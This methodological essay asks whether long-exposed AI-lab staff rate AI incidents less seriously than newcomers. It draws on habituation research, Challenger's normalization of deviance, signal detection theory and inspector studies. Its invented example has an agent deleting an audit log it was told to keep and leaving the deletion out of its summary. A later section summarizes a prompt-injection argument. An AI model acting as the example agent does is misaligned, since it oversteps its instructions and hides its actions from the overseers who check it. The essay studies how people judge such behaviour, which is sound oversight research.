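# Do Long-Exposed Staff Judge AI Incidents Less Seriously Than Newcomers Do?

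## The proposed test and the ideas behind it

People who work with AI systems every day see them misbehave far more often than anyone else does. For example, a model might ignore an instruction or edit a file it had no permission to touch. The habituation test is a proposed way to find out whether that exposure changes how seriously people take such behavior. Researchers would give the same incident file to veterans, who have had long and repeated exposure to this kind of evidence, and to newcomers, who have had little, and ask both groups to rate how serious the incident is. The prediction is that the veterans will give lower scores.

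An incident here is a documented case, in a test or in use, of an AI system acting against its instructions or its developers' intentions. The score is a severity rating, given as a number on a stated scale in answer to a stated question.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that AI companies report any concerning autonomous behavior they see in internal use, such as a model attempting an unauthorized action, even if no serious harm followed. It asks for a deliberately low threshold so that early warning signs get reported. But this depends on staff judgment, because someone must first decide that an episode is worth writing down. If years of similar episodes have dulled that person's reaction, the company will in practice be applying a higher threshold.

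### One incident, two scores

In an invented file, an engineer asks an AI agent, a model that runs commands on a computer by itself, to free up disk space on a test server, with the instruction "do not delete the audit log." Forty minutes later the agent deletes the audit log and some old backups, but its closing summary mentions only temporary files. Someone notices the next morning and restores the log from a copy. Judges score the episode from 1 (a routine fault) to 5 (stop using the model until someone understands what happened).

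An employee in her first week gives it a 4. The instruction was explicit, and the agent deleted the log people use to check what it did and catch misbehavior. Its summary also left out the deletion. She can't tell from the file whether the agent would do the same on a server that mattered.

A colleague with five years at the company gives it a 2. He has read a couple of hundred files like this one and followed up many of them. Usually the agent had run a broad clean-up command that deleted a whole directory, long after the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from. Agents' summaries leave out many things, most of them harmless. He keeps 4 and 5 for agents that look for a way around a block.

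Both scores are reasonable, but we can't tell from the veteran's 2 how he arrived at it. Suppose another veteran also gives the incident a 2 and explains, "we see these every week." She might be summarizing everything her colleague knows about clean-up commands, or how often they see these incidents might be her only reason.

### Habituation, calibrated updating and normalization of deviance

Habituation is the weakening of a response within one person through repetition alone, without that person learning anything about the danger. Psychologists define it slightly differently. A scoping review, *Habituation to pain*, cites the 2009 definition by Rankin and colleagues: a reduction in a behavioral response that results from repeated stimulation and is not explained by tired senses or muscles. The response also recovers over time. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific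 Habituation*, describe habituation as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli, so a habituated person has learned something, but not whether the thing she now ignores is dangerous.

If a veteran's low scores come from habituation, they should rise again after a long leave, whereas she would retain most of what she knows about agents. Dissegna and colleagues report that habituation can be specific to the setting in which it developed, so a veteran who reacts little to an entry in the usual incident tracker might react more strongly to the same entry in an unfamiliar format. Both predictions are extrapolations, because the research concerns responses to things like pain, which are very different from reading an incident report.

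Calibrated updating is a change in judgment that matches what the evidence shows about the actual risk. It is no error, and it can produce exactly the same drop in scores. Let the first-week employee stay for five years. She starts out believing that one log deletion in twenty leads to real damage, and she holds that belief about as firmly as if she had watched twenty cases and seen one go wrong. She then follows 180 more deletions to their end, and none does any damage. Standard Bayesian updating simply pools the new cases with the old:

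$$\frac{1 + 0}{20 + 180} = \frac{1}{200}$$

Her estimate has fallen from 5% to 0.5%. If the question is about likely harm, she should give a lower rating than she did in her first week.

The calculation assumes, though, that somebody checked how the 180 cases ended and that the next case resembles them. If nobody checked, she has learned almost nothing about damage from those cases, and her estimate should still be near one in twenty. If the company has since moved to a more capable model, the old cases are weaker evidence about the next one, and it is hard to say how much weaker.

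Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for a group coming to accept as normal what its own standards once marked as a warning. Because the group's shared standard has changed, a new hire can absorb it within days, with hardly any exposure to incidents. A laboratory that had thoroughly normalized some behavior might therefore show no gap between its veterans and its new hires, and the comparison would need outside judges to detect the change.

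### Challenger, and the idea's move to AI

Vaughan developed the concept from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rocket boosters had failed and let hot gas through. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described managers who broke rules to keep to the launch schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she began with the same view but found in the thirteenth month of the project that the supposed violations complied with NASA's rules.

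Vaughan pieced together from the archive a sequence that NASA and its contractor repeated launch after launch. Engineers found O-ring damage after a mission and treated it as a sign of potential danger. They analyzed it, then redefined it as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and after a successful mission that standard became the precedent for the next decision. Over the years they accepted more and more erosion, in what she calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment." Each of those flights was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't because of luck or a working safeguard. The people involved counted each one as a success.

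Repetition is part of her explanation. Once damage became frequent, she writes, engineers and managers took the signals for granted, "the repetition diminishing their importance." But most of her explanation concerns the organization rather than any individual's thinking. Budget cuts and an accelerated schedule made compromise ordinary. In the pre-launch reviews, arguments that lasted a day at the lowest tier had been cut to two pages and ten minutes by the top tier. Managers and engineers agreed with each other almost throughout.

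On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, did object. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they drew on earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F, and at liftoff it was 36°F. That is the calculation's requirement of similar cases, broken in practice: a run of warmer flights offered little reassurance about a morning that cold. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, call it "a logically invalid inference" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That seems too strong. Uneventful flights are evidence about flights like them. NASA's mistake was to stretch that evidence over conditions it did not cover, and to read the damage on the returning boosters as reassurance. (NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after foam struck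 its wing, and the investigators' report echoed the Challenger findings.)

Some of the outsiders' alarm about Challenger came from misreading, which complicates the common account of calm insiders and alarmed outsiders. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on charts for other shuttle components, because NASA's procedure required engineers to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. An engineer's memo warning of "catastrophe" used an official category that covered more than 700 parts. The outsiders were right that the joints were dangerous, but they had the considerable advantage of forming their view after the explosion, so a fair version of the test has to hide the outcome from everyone.

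The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves written the earlier risk assessments that accepted the erosion. The strongest warnings that night therefore came from veterans, once they faced a temperature outside their experience. This counts against a crude version of the habituation claim, in which exposure dulls people's response to every risk, but is consistent with a narrower version that applies only to risks that look familiar.

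The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI products in a 2025 essay. The software blogger Willison (2025) quotes its central passage. Rehberger argues that companies let a model's output trigger consequential actions even though models do not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker has planted text for them to read (prompt injection). Usually nothing bad happens, so vendors and their customers lower their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time." They mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Rehberger's argument is about what companies permit and offers little evidence of how any individual would score an incident, since a company can cut human checks to save money while its engineers stay as worried as ever.

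### New to what?

"Newcomer" can mean at least three things: new to the field, new to the organization, or new to the type of incident. A security engineer who joins an AI laboratory after twenty years at a bank is new to AI and to the company, but she has seen many cases of deleted logs. A researcher who moves between two AI laboratories is new only to the organization. Someone who has worked on chatbots for five years may be reviewing an incident involving an agent for the first time.

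The distinction is useful because the competing accounts link the gap to different kinds of experience. Habituation should depend on exposure to the type of incident, since that is what repeats. Normalization of deviance should depend on membership of the organization, so a researcher who has just changed laboratories would still be startled by local habits. Technical knowledge depends mostly on experience in the field. Comparisons from other professions usually mix these kinds of experience, and a gap between "experienced" and "inexperienced" judges is hard to interpret without knowing what the inexperienced group was new to.

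A little evidence suggests that the kind of experience matters more than the amount. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a small study of developers who write code with AI assistants, only two participants caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One had started developing with AI tools and the other before they existed, and the two also differed in seniority. Specific security knowledge and a habit of prompting for security seemed to explain why they caught the problems. Two people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to be wary of measuring exposure by years of service.

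The essay *Normalization of deviance*, on life in software companies, has anecdotes that bear on being new to an organization. It describes mentioning something that everyone at work finds normal and watching the listener's smile turn to horror. It also describes an otherwise very pleasant company that loses perhaps half of its new hires in the first year. This second example shows a problem for the test, because the veterans of such a company are the people who got through the first year, and they may differ from newcomers for reasons other than long exposure.

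### Four explanations of a gap

Suppose the veterans do score the deleted log lower. At least four things could be responsible.

1. Habituation. Repetition has worn down the veterans' reaction, and they would give the same low score to a dangerous incident that happened to look familiar.

2. Knowledge. The veterans know how similar cases ended and what the terms in the file mean, and the newcomers are overreacting. Vaughan told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that much of what looked suspicious to outsiders was normal practice in aerospace engineering. No test could simulate all the forces on a shuttle in flight, so engineers expected anomalies and learned by flying.

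3. Selection. The groups differ because of who joins and who leaves, and no individual has changed. Imagine ten hires, five of whom would score the file 4 and five of whom would score it 2, for an average of 3. Four of the worried ones quit. The six who remain average 2.3, and every one of them would give the score they would have given on their first day. Barkett and colleagues point to the public departures of safety researchers from AI companies between 2024 and 2026, which makes this more than a hypothetical. Selection can also work at the door, if the people who join a laboratory now are more worried than those who joined five years ago.

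4. Personal stakes. Veterans may have more to lose from a high score: a reputation built on the system, shares in the company, friends on the team that trained the model. Vaughan notes that specialization makes it hard for engineers to change jobs, which ties their loyalty to the employer. A judge with such ties could see the danger perfectly well and still write down a 2.

These can all operate at once, and normalization of deviance can involve several of them, because a group's standard depends on what its members have got used to, what they want and which of them have stayed. A researcher would look for the habituation signature, in which veterans rate the same incident as less serious than newcomers do and better knowledge does not explain the gap. This pattern would not prove habituation, because selection or personal stakes could also produce it. Ruling out better knowledge requires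 measuring how well each group distinguishes serious cases from harmless ones, separately from how much evidence each group needs before it calls a case serious.

### Has anyone run it on AI laboratory staff?

A search in October 2026 found no published comparison of severity ratings by veteran and newcomer staff at AI laboratories. The search was limited to one query of a preprint archive and one of the open web, with no follow-up, so it may have missed a study. A laboratory could also have run the comparison internally and not published the results.

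The closest published work is probably a paper by Barkett and colleagues, which compares AI development with Challenger, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They describe their contribution as conceptual. They concede that the departures of safety researchers and the repeated rewriting of company safety policies fit normalization of deviance, but fit equally well with organizations learning under difficult conditions. The evidence needed to distinguish the two is "not yet available." As a partial check, they suggest examining whether policy revisions follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitors' moves, which would point to normalization.

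That check concerns documents. For evidence about people, Barkett and colleagues propose a systematic analysis of testimony from researchers who have left, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI. Several of these accounts describe standards eroding as repeated deployments caused no visible harm, and they are worth collecting. But people who resigned in protest are an extreme sample. Their testimony can't show whether the colleagues who stayed had grown used to the incidents, understood them better, or had never been very worried.

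## What a difference in ratings can and cannot show

Suppose the newcomers at a laboratory call 58 of 100 incidents serious, and the veterans call only 24 of the same incidents serious. The veterans may have become better at telling serious incidents from harmless ones, so they raise fewer false alarms. Or they may be no better at it than the newcomers, and just want more evidence before they call an incident serious. Signal detection theory measures these two differences separately. It began with electronic signals, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses that include medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection.

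### Signal detection theory

The theory treats a judge's impression of each incident as a number, higher when the incident looks worse. Serious incidents produce higher numbers on average than harmless ones, but the ranges overlap, because a harmless clean-up can look worse than a dangerous act that resembles housekeeping. The judge picks a cut-off and flags everything above it. On the invented file's five-point scale, flagging might mean giving a 4 or a 5.

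The hit rate is the share of truly serious incidents that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless incidents flagged. Each rate depends on both the judge's skill and where the judge sets the cut-off. For example, a judge who flags everything has a perfect hit rate without telling serious incidents from harmless ones.

To separate the two, assume that the impressions from harmless incidents follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those from serious incidents follow the same curve shifted up by a distance d′. Let the judge's cut-off be at k. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28. Then z(false-alarm rate) equals −k and z(hit rate) equals d′ − k. Subtracting the first from the second removes the cut-off:

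$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

This is discrimination, and a judge who can't tell the two kinds apart has a d′ of 0. The threshold, c, is the distance from the cut-off to the point halfway between the two curves:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

A negative c means that the judge flags readily, and a positive c means that the judge is reluctant to.

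### Two groups of veterans

Suppose 20 of the 100 incidents are truly serious and 80 are harmless. Three groups judge them, and we treat each group as a single judge.

| Group | Serious, flagged (of 20) | Harmless, flagged (of 80) | All flagged | Correct calls (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 18 | 40 | 58 | 58 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Veterans A | 17 | 12 | 29 | 85 | 2.07 | 0 |
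| Veterans B | 12 | 12 | 24 | 80 | 1.29 | +0.39 |

Both groups of veterans flag far fewer incidents than the newcomers do. Group A raises 28 fewer false alarms and misses only one more serious case, so it has learned to tell serious incidents from the rest more accurately. Group B also raises 28 fewer false alarms but misses six more serious cases. Its d′ is the same as the newcomers' to within rounding, so it has only raised its threshold for flagging an incident.

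The share of correct calls would hide this. Group B gets 80 right and the newcomers get 58, which makes group B look much more expert. But most incidents are harmless, so anyone who flags less will be right more often, and a group that flagged nothing would also get 80 right.

The formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same width. If they don't, d′ changes with the threshold, which an analyst can detect from graded ratings but not from yes-or-no answers. A five-point scale has four cut-offs, so it gives four pairs of hit and false-alarm rates, which can be plotted as a curve. The area under that curve is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen serious incident above a randomly chosen harmless one. In the example, it would be about 82% for the newcomers and for group B, and 93% for group A.

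Small sets also create a practical problem. A judge who flags all 20 serious incidents has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the total each is divided by, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

Quality-control inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a higher threshold for calling an item faulty, rather than poorer discrimination between faulty and sound items, and the remedies that work for one would fail for the other. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, are less sure that research on sustained attention has separated the two. A higher threshold should reduce false alarms and poorer discrimination should increase them, but in many of the tasks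 used in this research, people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. The rate then can't fall noticeably, so the two causes can't be told apart. A set of incidents that were all either plainly harmless or plainly terrible would have the same problem, so the set needs to include harmless incidents that look bad enough to fool some of the judges.

### When a higher threshold is correct

Group B's higher threshold does not by itself show habituation, because the evidence can justify a higher threshold. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), Swets, Dawes and Monahan use mammograms to illustrate the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. If radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5%, they might catch 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of 100 healthy women. If they act at 2%, they might catch 95 and wrongly alarm 50. The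 radiologists are equally good at telling the two groups apart at either threshold, and choosing between the thresholds requires knowing how common cancer is and how much harm each kind of error does.

The best rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the incident were serious than if it were harmless. Multiplying it by the prior odds, p/(1−p), where p is the share of incidents that are serious, gives the odds that this one is. The judge should flag the incident when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, that means flagging when

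$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

(The full version in Swets and colleagues also counts the benefits of the two kinds of correct decision.)

A newcomer who thinks that one incident in five is serious has p = 0.20, so the first factor is 4. A veteran who has learned that the true share at her company is one in twenty has p = 0.05, so the factor is 19. If both consider a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, the newcomer should flag at a likelihood ratio above 0.4 and the veteran at one above 1.9. Under the equal-width assumption, the likelihood ratio at a judge's cut-off is e raised to the power c × d′, which is about 0.44 for the newcomers in the table and 1.66 for group B. Group B's threshold is therefore, if anything, slightly too low for people who know that one incident in twenty is serious.

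If a miss loses ten points and a false alarm loses one, group B does worst on the test set, losing 92 points against 60 for the newcomers and 42 for group A. But at the company's own rate of five serious incidents in a hundred, the newcomers would lose about 53 points and group B about 34. Group B's threshold is sensible for its job, but serious incidents are four times as common in the test set.

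Telling everyone the share of serious incidents in the set should shrink that difference, because people respond to such information. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* reports two experiments on detecting faint bodily stimuli, in which participants lowered c by an average of 0.21 when told that a stimulus was more probable. That shift is much smaller than the gap of about 1.03 between the newcomers and group B, though the tasks have little in common. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) note in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that people also adjust poorly to payoffs. A veteran who keeps a high threshold after hearing the true share may therefore be habituated, or may be slow to give up a rule that worked well for her.

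Dulled alarm may also leave the threshold unchanged. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, participants did a detection task, sometimes under threat of an electric shock. The threat raised d′ slightly, from 1.55 to 1.66, and had no detectable effect on c. If feeling threatened improves judgment in that way, a judge who no longer feels threatened might discriminate a little worse but keep the same threshold. A detection task is very different from judging an incident report, but the result is a reason not to treat c as a measure of how alarmed someone feels.

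### The outcome-standard problem

All of these calculations depend on knowing which 20 incidents were serious. Without that, we would know only that group A flagged 29 incidents and group B flagged 24. We couldn't calculate the hit and false-alarm rates needed for d′ and c, so we couldn't tell which group had learned to distinguish serious incidents from the rest and which had only become less easily worried.

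Fields differ in how well they can establish the truth. Swets and colleagues consider medicine's standard quite good, since surgery or autopsy can confirm a disease, but they point out that doctors mostly apply it to patients who already look ill. Other patients count as healthy if years of follow-up show no symptoms. Incident review has a worse form of this problem, because staff investigate the episodes that somebody flagged and the rest count as harmless without any check.

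Swets and colleagues also warn against letting the method under test help decide the correct answers, because it is then partly scored against itself. If a laboratory asked its most experienced people to settle which incidents were serious, the veterans' ratings in the study would look accurate partly because veterans had set the standard.

Ratings of catastrophic potential have no standard to be checked against. The agent in the invented file deleted an audit log, and someone restored it. Nobody has yet observed whether the same tendency would be disastrous in a more capable model with wider access. A long record without catastrophe is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If one incident in 10,000 led to catastrophe, a veteran who had followed 200 incidents to their end would have a 98% chance of never having seen a catastrophe.

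How bad someone considers each kind of error matters even more here. With p at one in 10,000, the first factor in the rule is 9,999. Someone who considers a missed catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should flag a file only if its likelihood ratio is above 10. Someone who considers it 100,000 times as bad should flag any file with a ratio above 0.1, which means flagging most files. These two people can agree about every fact in the file and about the probability of a catastrophe, and no record of outcomes will show that either is wrong.

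Some narrower questions have answers that can be checked. An engineer can rerun the task and count how often the agent deletes the log again, or check whether its summary left out the deletion. Judges can then be scored on how well they predict these results. A good score would show that veterans understand agents, which is some reason to trust their view of the larger danger. But they could predict an agent's habits accurately and still be wrong about what those habits will lead to.

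Statisticians can also estimate how serious an incident really was from the pattern of agreement among judges. The usual models assume that judges make their mistakes independently, but veterans of one laboratory may well make the same mistakes, and they would under normalization of deviance. The estimate would then present their shared error as the truth.

### Separating the judge from the incident

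Even without an outcome standard, it is possible to measure how lenient each judge is compared with the others. Examination boards need this because a candidate's mark depends partly on who happens to read the paper. Many of them use the many-facet Rasch model, an extension of the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Adapted to incidents, it is

$$\ln\frac{P_{njk}}{P_{nj(k-1)}} = S_n - L_j - \tau_k$$

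The left side is the logarithm of the odds that judge *j* gives incident *n* the score *k* rather than the score just below it. S is the severity of the incident, L is the leniency of the judge, and τ is how hard it is to get from the lower score to the higher one. (Examiners speak of a marker's "severity" in the place of L, because a harsh marker gives low marks. Here the judge who gives low scores is the lenient one.)

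If an incident has S = 1 and a step has τ = 0, a newcomer with L = −0.5 has log odds of 1.5, so when choosing between the two scores she gives the higher one 82% of the time. A veteran with L = +0.5 has log odds of 0.5 and gives it 62% of the time. The model estimates all the S, L and τ values together from the whole table of ratings. Judges don't all have to read the same files, but their files must overlap. If veterans rated only last year's incidents and newcomers only this year's, nobody could tell whether one group gave lower scores because it was more lenient or because its incidents were milder.

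Eckes applied the model to TestDaF, an examination in German as a foreign language, and found that raters differed strongly in severity but were fairly consistent in their overall ratings. A small group of veterans could therefore rate incidents more leniently than a small group of newcomers just because of who happened to take part.

The model can also include a term for how a particular kind of judge rates a particular kind of case. Testing researchers use such terms to look for bias. *Detecting differential rater severity in a high-stakes EFL classroom writing assessment* (Khamboonruang, 2023) gives the examples of raters whose judgment shifts with a candidate's gender, race or proficiency. For incidents, the term could show whether veterans are lenient about everything or only about the types they see every week. Habituation predicts the second pattern, but so does knowledge, since people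 learn most about the cases they see most.

The model can show that veterans are more lenient than newcomers but not that they are too lenient, because L is relative, usually with the average judge set to zero. The basic version also assumes that all judges discriminate equally well, but groups A and B differ in how well they discriminate. Analysts can check for judges whose ratings fit the model badly, but they would still need an outcome standard to interpret the misfit.

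### Anchoring vignettes

A veteran's 2 and a newcomer's 4 might express the same opinion. If the veteran reserves 5 for the worst incident she has ever seen, and she has seen many, she will give lower ratings than a newcomer who finds the same incidents equally serious. Survey researchers had this problem when comparing answers across countries, and they responded with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases that everyone rates in addition to answering the real question. Because everyone rates the same cases, differences in those ratings show differences in how people use the scale.

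Having both groups also rate a mild case and a grave one can help show whether veterans judge the deleted log less seriously or just use the scale differently. Suppose newcomers give a 2 to an agent that puts a report in the wrong folder, a 4 to the deleted log, and a 5 to an agent that copies customers' passwords to an outside server and hides the evidence. If veterans rate these cases 1, 2 and 3, both groups have placed the log between the other two, and much of the gap may come from how they use the scale. If veterans instead rate them 2, 2 and 5, they agree with newcomers about the mild and grave cases but disagree about the log itself.

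The method works only if both groups perceive the anchor cases in the same way, and habituation could prevent that. Veterans who have read hundreds of files may have grown used to stolen passwords as well. Habituation would then explain their low rating of the grave anchor, and correcting for that rating would remove the effect the study was meant to detect. Anchors from outside the veterans' daily work, such as an accident at a chemical plant, would avoid this problem. But the method also requires people to use the scale in the same way for the anchors and the real cases, and a 3 for a chemical leak may not mean the same as a 3 for a deleted log. Using both kinds of anchor and comparing the results is probably the best available compromise.

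### Drift among examination markers

Examination markers judge the same kind of evidence repeatedly, sometimes for years, and testing researchers have tracked how their standards change. The standards moved in several directions, which is evidence against the idea that repetition by itself makes judges milder.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in the Golden State Examination over five successive periods and found that both harsh and mild raters moved towards the average. Some of this shift could be a statistical artefact, since a rater may have looked extreme in the first period partly because of an unusual batch of essays. Any real shift looks more like raters settling on a common standard than like any one rater's response weakening with repetition.

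Over longer periods the changes look small. The testing company Measurement Incorporated summarizes a study of a large assessment program in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*. Mathematics scoring stayed relatively stable, and short answers in English were marked slightly more harshly over time. Essays were marked slightly more harshly on some traits and moderately more leniently on others. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. The company scores tests for a living and so has an interest in showing that scoring is stable, though a summary written to flatter it would be unlikely to report changes in both directions.

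Lamprianou's *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* followed the raters of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, which made it hard, though not impossible, to predict one year's behavior from the last. Past data also became less useful as the group's membership changed. A veteran's leniency measured once may therefore be a poor guide to her leniency a year later, and a researcher who compares veterans with newcomers only once could mistake a group's temporary leniency for an effect of long exposure.

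*Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) is the closest match to the proposed test. It compared novice raters, experienced raters and team leaders marking an English essay, and found that the three groups had similar accuracy overall and similar changes in accuracy over time. However, essay marking is a setting that favors this result, because weak essays don't threaten anyone and raters therefore have little alarm to lose through repeated exposure.

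## Inspectors and auditors who return to the same site

Restaurant inspectors, unlike essay markers, look for things that make people ill. Inspection agencies also record who visited each site, when, and what they reported, so researchers can check whether an inspector's reports change as she gets to know a site.

### Florida's restaurants

Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied 426,831 inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants between 2003 and 2010. On each visit, one of the state's 358 inspectors completed a 55-item form covering problems such as food kept at the wrong temperature. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 9.36 violations on average, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by inspectors who had been there before.

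The number of violations cited at a restaurant jumps when a new inspector arrives, drops sharply on her second visit, and then declines slightly until someone else takes over. For a restaurant whose previous inspector came four times, Jin and Lee's regression predicts 0.29 fewer critical violations on the new inspector's second visit than on her first, but only another 0.013 fewer on her third. The average inspection found 1.62 critical violations. If restaurants fixed whatever the inspector cited, that would explain the drop after her first visit, but not the jump when the next inspector arrives.

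### Why a restaurant got a new inspector

If the agency had sent new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants, the gap would reflect the restaurants rather than the inspectors. According to Jin and Lee, the agency typically assigned inspectors to territories near their homes, and one or two inspectors usually covered a zip code. Retirements and new hires explained many of the changes of inspector. Jin and Lee had no personnel records, so they treated an inspector's first appearance in the data as her hiring and her last as her retirement.

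Jin and Lee then checked whether a bad inspection made a change of inspector more likely, which would have been a problem for their results. Each additional violation lowered the chance of a new inspector at the next inspection by 0.14 percentage points. Critical violations taken separately raised the chance slightly, and the two say they have no good explanation for this.

The stronger check uses only changes of inspector predicted by local retirements and hires, because restaurants don't control when their inspectors retire. The estimated gap for critical violations was about 0.27 per inspection with or without this restriction. For non-critical violations, it nearly tripled, from 0.39 to 1.14, so the size of that gap is less certain. Still, selective rotation seems unlikely to explain the gap as a whole.

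The case against regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the businesses they inspect, is weaker. Jin and Lee dismiss capture based on how the agency works and do not test for it directly. The timing gives them some support, because inspections were about six months apart on average and most of the drop came by the second visit, which left little opportunity for a friendship to develop. However, new inspectors reported 32% more critical violations than returning ones where the previous inspector had made one to three visits, and about 50% more where she had made four or more. A slowly growing relationship could produce that wider gap.

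### Adapting restaurants and fading attention

Jin and Lee propose two explanations for the gap. The first is that restaurants adapt to the inspector they expect. If she is strict about bathrooms and relaxed about food temperature, the staff scrub the bathrooms and neglect the refrigerator. A new inspector who cares about temperature then finds many violations. The second is that inspectors pay closer attention on a first visit, when they don't yet know where the problems are.

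To separate these explanations, they estimated a model that in simplified form is

$$\ln(\text{expected violations}) = \beta_1 N + \beta_2 NV + \beta_3 V + \beta_4 (s_{\text{now}} - s_{\text{last}}) + \text{controls}$$

N is 1 if the inspector is new to the restaurant and 0 otherwise. V is the number of visits the last inspector had made, and s is an inspector's strictness across all the restaurants she visits. The controls include a separate baseline for every restaurant and every inspector. β₄ should be positive if restaurants adapt to the last inspector's strictness, and β₁ should be positive if new inspectors pay closer attention regardless of whom they replace.

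For critical violations, β₁ is 0.151 and β₂ is 0.010. When V is 1, a new inspector reports about 17.5% more violations than the previous inspector would have reported on her second visit (e^(0.151 + 0.010) ≈ 1.175).

| Type of violation | Returning inspectors | New inspectors | Raw gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1.47 | 2.01 | 37% | 17.5% |
| Risk factor | 2.36 | 3.05 | 29% | 14.6% |
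| Non-critical | 3.54 | 4.31 | 22% | 12.7% |

Jin and Lee say the remaining gap of 13 to 18% is likely due to closer attention. They found little sign that restaurants adapt to an inspector's strictness. An inspector 65% stricter than her predecessor finds only 1.9% more critical violations because of the mismatch. The mismatch has no effect on risk factors and a negative effect on non-critical violations.

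Only fading attention resembles habituation, because when restaurants adapt, the inspector's judgment stays the same. Jin and Lee didn't measure attention, but infer that it fades from the gap that remains after their controls. They take no position on why. It could fade for two reasons that don't involve repetition itself dulling her response. She may rationally check less because checking takes effort and a corner that was clean twice is probably clean again, which would be close to calibrated updating. Or she may be reluctant to contradict her own earlier reports, which is closer to a personal stake.

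The timing also fits habituation poorly. A habituated response should recover with time, yet a single visit six months earlier accounts for nearly the whole drop. Longer intervals between inspections were also associated with slightly fewer violations, whereas recovery would predict more. The interval finding is only weak evidence, because the estimate pools new and returning inspectors.

Another of Jin and Lee's results comes closer to the proposed test. Inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections anywhere in the data reported 18 to 27% more violations than experienced ones. These inspectors were new to the work as well as to the restaurant. Because the model uses a separate baseline for each inspector, strict inspectors quitting early can't easily explain the difference. Jin and Lee suggest that novices remember their training best and are still learning where to look. Some of the violations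 they reported may also have been trivial, but there is no way to check this from Florida's inspection records.

### Medical device recalls as an outcome standard

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) tested how well the results of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants predicted later product recalls. The data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Ball explains in the trade magazine Today's Medical Developments that they chose recalls because recalls are hard to manipulate, whereas a drop in violations might only mean that the plant has improved.

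An inspection could end with no action, voluntary action or official action. The researchers used a Cox model, which estimates how the rate of recalls depends on the plant and its inspections. Inspection results predicted recalls reliably overall, but they became unreliable as the investigator gained experience of that plant. In one version of the model in Ball and colleagues' online appendix, plants with a "no action" result had a recall rate about 27% lower than plants that faced official action. Each further visit by the same investigator removed roughly half of that difference.

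In signal detection terms, returning investigators had poorer discrimination but no detectable change in threshold. Their inspections were about as likely as anyone's to end in official action, although the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a modest shift. Their verdicts became less informative rather than milder, which does not match the pattern expected from habituation. Comparing only average severity would not have revealed this change.

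However, the plants themselves may have changed. Regardless of the inspection result, the recall rate was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Only 171 of the inspections were third visits, so the 57% figure is less certain. If conditions at the plants had deteriorated, an unchanged rate of official action would mean that investigators had become more lenient towards the same conditions. Siemsen suggests in the release that familiarity between managers and a returning investigator may let a plant relax its standards.

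The appendix also distinguishes consecutive visits by one investigator from visits separated by someone else's inspection. Recalls became more frequent with consecutive visits and less frequent with interrupted ones. The recall data fit three explanations. A habituated investigator might have recovered during the interruption, the plant's staff might have stayed careful because they could not count on seeing the same person, or the investigator in between might have found what the first one overlooked.

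Two other results in the appendix help narrow down the cause. The loss of predictive power remains when the model gives each investigator a separate baseline, so it does not come from careless investigators making more return visits. Experience at other plants, which averaged about 23 inspections, did not weaken the predictions. It should have had some effect if repeated exposure to faulty manufacturing dulled investigators in general, so the loss comes from familiarity with one plant.

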